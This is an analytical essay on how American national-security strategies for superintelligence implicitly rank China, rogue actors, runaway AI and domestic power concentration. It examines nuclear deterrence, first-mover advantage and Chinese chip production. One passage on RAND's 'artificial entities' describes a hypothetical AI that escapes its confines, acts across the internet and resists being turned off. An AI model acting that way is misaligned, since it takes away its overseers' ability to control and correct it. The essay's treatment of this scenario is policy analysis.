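# How American national-security strategies for superintelligence rank China, rogue actors and threats at home

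## The documents and how to read a ranking from them

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2024 several influential American authors have treated it as a matter of national security, roughly as an earlier generation treated the atomic bomb, and have written strategies for a government that may have to deal with it within years. They worry about China, terrorists, small hostile states and AI that escapes human control, and much less about what a president or company head might do with such a system at home. None of them ranks these dangers explicitly, but their proposals imply a ranking because nobody can guard against everything equally. An author who chooses a safeguard, decides who should control it and accepts its side effects is also judging who is dangerous.

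### Four documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the essays in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for a general audience. In June 2024 he guessed that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 developers would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He expected some form of government AGI project, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade. The thesis of the chapter on China is that "the United States must win".

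The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a bipartisan nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded in October 2021. Its six-page *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* came out in January 2025, with a subject line about making sure America wins the AGI competition with China. The memo argues that American companies have the best-performing models but the Chinese Communist Party has the better-organized effort, and that Washington should answer with large national programs of its own.

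Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published their paper on AGI in February 2025. Mitre, who had been executive director of the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on March 25. He opens his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), by asking what the government would do if a leading lab announced that its next model could do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre gives no date for AGI and calls its pace uncertain, but he thinks it is plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, that the national-security community should plan for it now.

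*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the last of the four documents, appeared in March 2025 and addresses governments in general, including rivals of the United States. It describes three threats: rival states, rogue actors (its term for terrorist groups and small pariah states) and AI systems that nobody controls. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and they want governments to turn that expectation into a stable form of deterrence.

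The paper's second author, Eric Schmidt, founded SCSP. In January 2025, SCSP asked the incoming president for several programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. Two months later, the paper warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the attacks it was supposed to make impossible. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the paper was responding to a proposal from a congressional commission on China, while SCSP had asked for a set of parallel programs. Still, the difference suggests that knowing who paid for a document, or who sits on whose board, won't reveal what its authors fear most.

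### Words the authors share, more or less

RAND and SCSP write about AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues write about superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner writes about both. The two terms overlap more than they seem to. Mitre's AGI has "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence", so at its upper end it covers much of what the others call superintelligence. SCSP divides AGI into levels, with one "level" expected in 2025 and "virtuoso" levels still to come. Aschenbrenner treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. He argues that once AGI exists, hundreds of millions of copies of it could do AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, leading to superintelligence. So when one author attributes a danger to AGI and another attributes the same danger to superintelligence, they may well mean the same kind of system.

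Two more terms, compute and model weights, recur in discussions of how to keep AI away from someone. Compute is the stock of specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run or change the model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium because they are physical objects that a government can count and track, and it can pursue those who smuggle them. Weights are stored in a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model at scale, so proposals for keeping AI away from someone usually try to control both chips and weights.

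### Intent times capability

Defense analysts have a standard piece of arithmetic for threats: threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to an article on disarmament that J. David Singer published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1958. Singer's own version is a little longer:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

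Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, a threat scores near zero if either factor is near zero. Britain has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American officials don't worry about them because they estimate British intent to attack at almost zero. A cult that wants to kill millions but has no means of doing so also scores near zero.

A strategy can therefore reduce a threat by changing what an enemy intends or by limiting what it can do, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses one method for each kind of enemy. It says that deterrence "constrains the intent of superpowers", while for terrorists it aims to limit what AI they can get. This split is sensible, because no one expects to take AI away from China or to talk terrorists out of attacking.

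Singer's words "perception" and "estimated" dropped out as the formula came into common use, but they should have stayed. Estimates of intent in particular are guesswork, and intent can change quickly. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat fell to zero when the Soviet Union collapsed, because the intent disappeared even though the weapons remained. "Zero" seems too low, since the warheads were still in Russia when Western estimates of Russian intent rose again.

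If an author believes that whoever holds superintelligence can overpower everyone else, the capability term in this formula is enormous for every possible holder and no longer helps to tell them apart. The ranking then depends on how likely each actor is to get the system and what the author expects each to do with it. An author who rates a foreign government's intent high and his own government's at zero will find a huge threat abroad and none at home, however much power he proposes to give it, because the formula multiplies capability by intent. The accuracy of his ranking therefore depends heavily on whether that zero is right.

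Criminal investigators use a finer division into means, motive and opportunity. Motive is roughly intent, while means and opportunity split capability into having the tool and having the chance to use it. This split helps show why insiders are a threat. A foreign spy agency may have every motive to steal a model's weights and plenty of skilled hackers, but still need a lapse in a lab's security to get in. The head of that lab, or the general in charge of a government AI project, gets both means and opportunity from the job, so the only protections left are a lack of motive and whatever checks other people have placed on the position.

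Greenhough notes a resemblance to the risk manager's formula, probability times impact, but neither version includes the size of the harm, which any ranking of dangers also needs. Neither version has much room for accidents, though these documents discuss them at length.

### Five tests

Since the authors give no ranking, a reader has to work it out from what they do give. Five questions help.

1. Whom does the author name? SCSP's subject line names China, and the memo never mentions terrorists. This is the easiest test to apply and the weakest. A memo about competition with China was always going to name China.

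2. How grave does the author say the harm would be, and how permanent? Permanence deserves extra weight, since countries do recover from terrible attacks. Aschenbrenner points out that past dictatorships always ended, and argues that superintelligence could remove nearly everything that used to end them. Hendrycks and colleagues say something similar about losing control of AI: there may be one chance to get it right, with no way back to a safer arrangement. By this test alone, runaway AI would be at or near the top of their list.

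3. Which threats get a remedy of their own? Here the same paper looks different. It has three threats and three lines of effort (deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness), and one might expect them to pair off. They don't. Deterrence is mainly for rival states and nonproliferation mainly for rogue actors, while competitiveness is about national strength in general. Loss of control has no line to itself. Its remedies lie scattered across all three, partly in the threat to sabotage a reckless rival, partly in technical safeguards, partly in legal rules for AI agents.

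4. Who gets to apply the remedy? SCSP wants the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that someone has turned against the United States. People don't hand that sort of tool to an office they regard as a threat. Either they have judged its intentions safe or the question never came up, and it is often hard to tell which.

5. Which risk will the author accept in order to reduce another? Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind a rival. For comparison they bring up the Manhattan Project, where Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable. Compton's answer was three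 in a million. Ten percent is more than thirty thousand times that. An official who takes the ten percent has ranked the rival above the machine, whatever he says in speeches. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near Compton's figure.

When the answers conflict, the remedies and trade-offs in a document should count for more than how it names and describes the dangers. Unlike calling a danger catastrophic, proposing to spend money on it or to run some other risk because of it requires at least a small sacrifice.

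Omissions are harder to interpret. Someone writing to a president-elect has obvious reasons not to list presidents among the dangers, and someone testifying before senators is in much the same position. A threat's absence from these documents is therefore weak evidence of what the author privately believes. It is better evidence of what would happen if officials followed the advice, because they would not build protections that the plan leaves out.

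### RAND's five problems

Mitre's RAND paper provides the least evidence for the tests because none of its five problems is the name of an actor. The problems are wonder weapons, systemic shifts, empowered nonexperts, artificial entities and instability.

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive edge. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to hit back the same way. The owner might be China, but it might equally be the United States, an ally or, in principle, the company whose model found the holes. Wonder weapons are at the top of the problem list, but in the video that goes with his testimony, Mitre also urges the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" of its own.

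Systemic shifts are slower. As armed forces adopt AGI on a large scale, it could change whether hiding beats finding, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether central command beats letting units decide for themselves. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. This is in tension with the wonder weapon, where being first is what matters, and he doesn't try to resolve it. If adoption matters more, the dangers include a Pentagon that adopts AGI badly as well as a rival that adopts it well.

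Empowered nonexperts are people whom AGI could coach through building a weapon of mass destruction. Mitre calls the AI in this role a "malicious mentor". He adds that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building one, though he thinks AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves may narrow the gap. The nonexpert could be a terrorist cell or one person with a grudge, foreign or American. The threat also involves a developer who released the model or failed to guard it.

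With artificial entities, the danger is the AI itself. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confines, acts on its own across the internet and, in the extreme case, resists attempts to turn it off. Measuring a threat as intent times capability works less well here. Such a system might pursue objectives, which is somewhat like having intent, but they would not be any government's objectives. Either an American or a Chinese lab could build it by mistake.

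Instability can arise without a malicious actor. Nations and corporations are racing for AGI, each afraid that the winner will keep the benefits, and the race makes conflict more likely. Mitre argues that decisions to act will depend on perceived capabilities and rivals' intentions as well as actual capabilities, and that a misreading could set off preemptive moves or an arms buildup. This is Singer's formula with the word "estimated" restored. Two governments that would both be content to leave each other alone can still end up in a crisis if each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Everyone in the race, including the United States, adds to the danger.

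RAND's researchers have mostly kept to this way of sorting. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is organized around two conditions that humanity has to secure: people must keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and the world needs a security order stable enough to make that possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) goes further on instability. It calls an all-out race a serious risk to the United States in its own right and offers a strategy for coming through the transition safely whichever way the race goes. All of this work treats China as a competitor but does not organize everything else around it.

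On the naming test, the written testimony mentions China once, in a remark that labs in the United States, China and elsewhere are all chasing AGI. The video adds a contingency in which "the Chinese get ahead", alongside one in which humans lose control. On gravity, Mitre describes several of the problems in strong terms but never says which is worst, and nothing in the text suggests that he numbered them one to five in order of priority. On remedies, he suggests three general tasks, none of them specific to a single problem: understanding the technology, looking for military uses and preparing for contingencies.

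Mitre gave a talk that June to SMA, a research program that serves the US military. According to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before anyone else adds to the instability, and probably cuts corners on control as well. Mitre doesn't say which problem he would let get worse to make progress on another, and he would have to make that choice to rank the five.

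The only clear result is that the United States government applies the remedy in every case. Its role is to understand, experiment and plan. Although it is also one of the competitors whose race causes instability, Mitre never treats it as an actor whose intentions someone should estimate.

None of the five problems is domestic concentration of power, meaning that a small group inside the country, such as a president or a few company heads, gains control that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check. Mitre's wonder weapon is aimed at a foreign enemy and upsets the military balance "in key theaters", his systemic shifts concern power between states, and his corporations race for dominance without turning on the government that hosts them. He treats the state as a single actor, with nobody inside it competing for control. This may only reflect what a defense subcommittee expects to hear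 about, and it doesn't show that Mitre and Predd think such a takeover unlikely. But Mitre offers the five problems as a rubric for judging the next National Defense Strategy, and a strategy could score well on all five while putting the most powerful AI in the country under one office that nobody else can overrule.

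## The premise that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest

Strategies that put China first usually rely on the claim that the first state to build superintelligence could impose its will on all the others. If that claim is wrong, a rival's intentions matter much less. Suppose China built superintelligence a year before the United States and gained about as much as a country gains from a better fighter jet. Its government would still be a reason for caution, but American planners would handle the threat the way they already handle Chinese ships and missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could fall behind on hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere, but could not do the same with superintelligence.

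The claim also affects what people are prepared to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Some participants believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit from reaching a capability before one's rivals. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Some of those processes are also checks on the people in charge.

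### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems are better scientists than the best humans, a country could run billions of them day and night. He expects that setting them to work on weapons would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He asks readers to imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with armies going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

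Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a lead in superintelligence could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in things like guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could have the same effect.

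The arithmetic is roughly right. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. But the coalition's lead was in equipment its soldiers already had and had trained with. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped after its complete victory and left Saddam Hussein in power. The war is good evidence that an army with a large technological lead can destroy another in the desert, which hardly anyone disputes, but it's much weaker evidence that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.

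Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Finally, he says it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The Gulf War arithmetic doesn't support this, because at ten times the normal speed, three months yields only two and a half years of progress. Making 20 years of progress in that time would require research to run at eighty times the normal speed. He therefore invokes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build their own successors very quickly. A few months could then separate a country with roughly human-level AI from one with something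 far beyond it. The leader might not need new armies, because its first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them, or design a disease for which only the leader had the cure.

Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he doesn't think the leader would need anything godlike to win.

### Two tiers of dominance

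Hendrycks and colleagues divide the advantage into two tiers. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. With a "strategic monopoly", the state would escape nuclear retaliation as well, and its leaders could decide its rivals' fate. This might require a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile shield that stops whatever an enemy fires back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

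*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could gain a monopoly through intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. Its example is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The leader's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely.

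"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from a premise similar to Aschenbrenner's but draws the opposite conclusion. Aschenbrenner wants America to build superintelligence first, while the paper expects rivals to sabotage any such attempt. The paper's prediction only requires rivals to believe that a monopoly is possible, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan works only if it really is.

Most of the case for ranking a foreign rival far above every other danger depends on superintelligence overcoming nuclear deterrence. A hostile state with only subnuclear dominance could black out cities and win regional wars, but it couldn't order a nuclear-armed country to surrender. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as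 the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader must also reach a point after which it can hold its lead indefinitely.

Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield as a possible superweapon, but they also recall that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build one during the Cold War, proved unfeasible despite heavy spending. Superintelligence might succeed where those engineers failed, but it would have to overcome an enemy's efforts to defeat the shield.

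### Whether AI could beat nuclear weapons

RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors disagree on many points, including the risks of speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes people cut corners. The political scientist James Fearon's chapter bears most directly on monopoly. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence and doubts that it would free anyone from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

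Fearon begins by noting that before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat an army to reach the cities behind it. Now a nuclear-armed country that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its opponent's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it doesn't need a powerful ally to deter an invasion. A richer or cleverer attacker therefore gains little against a nuclear power unless it can destroy nearly all the weapons first or stop nearly all of them in flight.

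A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole thing. If a plan had a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would work only about 37 percent of the time. An attacker could improve those odds by aiming several weapons at each target, but Fearon's deeper objection is that even a brilliant AI couldn't reliably estimate the odds without a real test to learn from.

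The defender can also respond, in many cases without advanced AI. It could add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

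Someone can always object that a smarter AI would defeat these measures too. Fearon compares this objection to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, including brainwashing the officers who guard the missiles, no defense would work. But he argues that racing to get such an AI first wouldn't make much sense either, because no accountability mechanism would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. This weakens the case for ranking a foreign rival first on the grounds that superintelligence would be all-powerful.

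His argument is weakest on timing. Building decoys or moving submarines takes years, and an attacker's AI might improve faster than that. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science of submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that boat's service life. They don't predict this, and they say nobody yet has a sound way to project how much AI will speed up science. But their example shows how a country could lose the protection of its submarines even while following a sensible procurement schedule.

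If the defender is Russia or the United States, it starts with thousands of nuclear weapons in place, and the attacker has to be confident of stopping almost all of them. I would need much more evidence to believe an attacker could justify that confidence than to believe AI will make submarines easier to find.

Fearon concedes more about conventional war. An AI that could fix every vulnerability in its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's communications "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". China might use such an advantage in the first days of an attack on Taiwan. His argument therefore largely allows for subnuclear dominance, at least for a while, but not for a strategic monopoly.

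Leaders may not agree with him, though. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, shares Mitre's worry that mistaken beliefs could provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Another objection is that armies rarely win because their side invented something first. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a particular weapon. The effect of such a technology depends heavily on how organizations adopt it. Because companies develop much of the technology for civilian customers, it may also spread quickly and leave the inventor with little advantage. In *Engines of power*, Jeffrey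 Ding and Allan Dafoe also compare AI to electricity, and they criticize much scholarship for treating it as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers.

RAND's distinction between wonder weapons and systemic shifts is similar, because the shifts come from adopting AGI well. According to SMA's summary of his talk, Mitre said that no AI wonder weapon exists yet and that the first country to adopt AGI successfully might gain a decisive strategic advantage. So countries can still race, but the one with the best lab may not win.

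The first state to build superintelligence may not be able to use everything it produces. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made this point to Pruet and colleagues by saying that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. A superb design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supply chains and trained units, and Fearon notes that each of these involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

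Horowitz was writing mainly about narrow AI applications, however, and he allowed that leads would matter more if military AI were hard to build from commercial products. Unlike electricity, superintelligence could help people adopt it by designing factories, planning supply chains and writing training manuals. Building the factories and getting generals to agree would still take time, but adoption might be much faster than it was for electricity.

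Hacking involves the least delay, which may be why cyberattacks appear in nearly every version of the decisive-advantage argument. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is skeptical of most AI superweapons but agrees that hacking is where AI could most plausibly far outperform humans. He adds that no AI can reliably get into systems with no outside connection. Fearon objects that the effects of a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would wear off, so the attacker would have to follow up by bombing the target or overthrowing its government.

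### What military superiority can buy

Even a large advantage may not get a country what it wants. Weisiger points out that enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even the best plan can fail. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which now looks like genius, was a gamble. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been risky. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets.

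Politics also limits what a country can do with military superiority, because better weapons don't make a war's goal more important to voters. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq and couldn't impose the governments it wanted. As in most wars, it committed only part of its strength to a limited goal and went home when the goal no longer seemed worth the lives and money.

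If robots did the fighting, though, fewer families would be asking why their children were there. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would make war politically easier for this reason. A state with a strategic monopoly also might not need to occupy anyone. It could make demands and destroy whatever it liked until the other side complied.

The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. The American arsenal was small and Washington was unwilling to start a preventive war, so the blockade doesn't prove that monopolies are useless, but it suggests that what a government is willing to do with a monopoly matters as much as having one.

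### How long a lead lasts

So far, leads in AI have been short. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Futurism, put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that money and chips haven't given the United States a lasting lead, even though it had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that current security can't stop states from stealing models.

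Whether four months is a long time depends on how the benefits of AI arrive. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits arrive gradually, the country that is behind loses little by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, a small lead might be decisive. They give military planning as an example of how an abrupt gain could happen. Some traps look attractive for the first several moves and turn bad only later, so a planner who can't look that far ahead will walk into them. If one side's AI becomes able to plan slightly further ahead, that side might suddenly be able to set a whole class of traps that the other side can't avoid.

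Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, puts numbers on the question. He models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The equation for AI quality is, in words:

Change in quality gap = head start + λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

The second term matters most. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying, but if it is positive, better AI helps build still better AI and the gap keeps widening. The last term represents what the leader learns by using its AI. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the initial advantage faded. "Fast capital" in the table means that investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

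| Head start | Runs that converge, fast capital | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast capital | Runs with a 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start barely affects whether the follower catches up, but mostly affects how far behind it ends up if it doesn't. This gives Aschenbrenner some support, since even a three-month head start can be enough to start a runaway lead.

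But these percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ. Drawing λ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50 meant that about five runs in eight assumed self-reinforcing AI progress. Those runs made up 96 percent of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. That implies that nearly four in five of the self-reinforcing runs ended in such a gap, compared with roughly one in twenty of the others. How long a lead will last therefore depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion happens, which the model takes as an input.

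The model also implies a slower timeline than Aschenbrenner's. In the runs with self-reinforcing progress that reached a 100-fold income gap, it took about ten years on average, which leaves a rival time to respond or panic. A short companion piece to *Decisive Economic Advantage* cautions that the model doesn't trace military or geopolitical power and leaves out allies. The American economy is already far more than 100 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States still can't safely invade North Korea.

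### What each side would have to show

People who think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage would have to show that AI can speed up weapons development as much as software development, and that the leader could deploy the new weapons before rivals copied or countered them. To argue that it would gain a strategic monopoly, they would also have to show that the leader could be confident of escaping retaliation. Skeptics would have to show that countermeasures would work in time against an attacker whose AI keeps improving, and that factories, testing and bureaucracy would still cause delays when AI does most of the planning. The history of earlier technologies can't settle the question, because none of them could do its own research.

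On present evidence, it is reasonable to fear that one state could gain temporary dominance below the nuclear level, but a strategic monopoly is much more speculative. That weakens the case for ranking China far above every other threat, though an aggressive China with a temporary edge could still do terrible damage in Asia. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AI to make biological weapons or turn a society against itself.

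His argument is much less reassuring about danger at home. The nuclear weapons that protect China and the United States from each other don't protect citizens from their own government. A president or general who wanted to use AI to seize power wouldn't have to find another country's nuclear submarines, so an AI far too weak to dominate the world might be strong enough.

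## Whether China can compete: chips, power and stolen models

*Situational Awareness* argues that China could become a serious competitor once its leaders took AGI seriously, because it would "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". In 2024, many Americans in the field assumed that export controls on chips had left China unable to compete, which Aschenbrenner thought was complacent. He granted that the best Chinese models only matched those of second-tier American labs, and that some were close copies. Yi-34B, for instance, used essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, a model Meta had published, with a few lines of code changed. But he compared China to Google, which people had dismissed when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and which was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

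The plan requires China both to steal algorithms and to have more chips and power. The United States would still have any algorithm China stole, so a successful theft would leave both countries with the same knowledge. The country with more chips and power would then be ahead, and Aschenbrenner thought that could well be China.

### Good enough chips, but too few of them

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. By 2024 Chinese factories could make 7-nanometer chips, but export controls kept them from buying the machines they needed to go much smaller. Aschenbrenner thought 7 nanometers was enough. Nvidia's A100 was a 7-nanometer chip, and he attributed most of the progress in AI chips to better design.

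Aschenbrenner calculated that China was paying two to three times as much for the same chip performance. A Huawei Ascend 910B sold for about $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's A100, while Nvidia's newer H100 did perhaps three times as much for $20,000 to $25,000. He thought even this gap overstated China's problem. On his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12 percent of the total, so tripling that cost would make the data center about a quarter more expensive.

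His price estimate has held up well. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the new Ascend 950DT and compares it with Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000. The B300 does 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. The two chips may be tied on memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) per dollar, which matters more for some work.

Huawei can't make enough AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia, whose chips are far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100), Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Both countries have other AI chip companies, but Huawei is China's leading designer, and it can't meet demand even at home. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's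 own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

Aschenbrenner called production volume a critical open question, but he underrated memory. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor. He remarked in a footnote that Huawei still used Western memory and that, for some reason, the United States didn't control its export. The United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI now considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production.

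Huawei's past output also relied more on foreign parts than it seemed to. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

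### Plenty of power

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. He imagined a trillion-dollar cluster that would need 100 gigawatts. He pointed out that in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American projects spent years waiting for permits.

Aschenbrenner was right about power constraints in America. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, waits for the largest gas turbines reached six years, and manufacturers had sold their full output through 2027. American companies got around the shortage mostly by burning gas, and Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single planned data center. China has kept building too, including a pair of floating wind turbines 70 kilometers off its southern coast, as tall as a 73-storey building (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US,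 this is the one advantage China has*, 2026).

But more electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size for Epoch AI by counting the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs. Its four AI buildings could power 286 megawatts of computers. The three in operation have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

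On these numbers China is nowhere near outbuilding the United States. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together provide less computing power than Colossus 2, a single American data center with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry projects that the Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Aschenbrenner's 100 gigawatts would take about 350 sites of that size, and China could probably power them long before it could fill them with chips.

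### Borrowed chips

Chinese labs can also buy, smuggle or rent American technology. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of the next model from DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, and that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' requests on Western chips.

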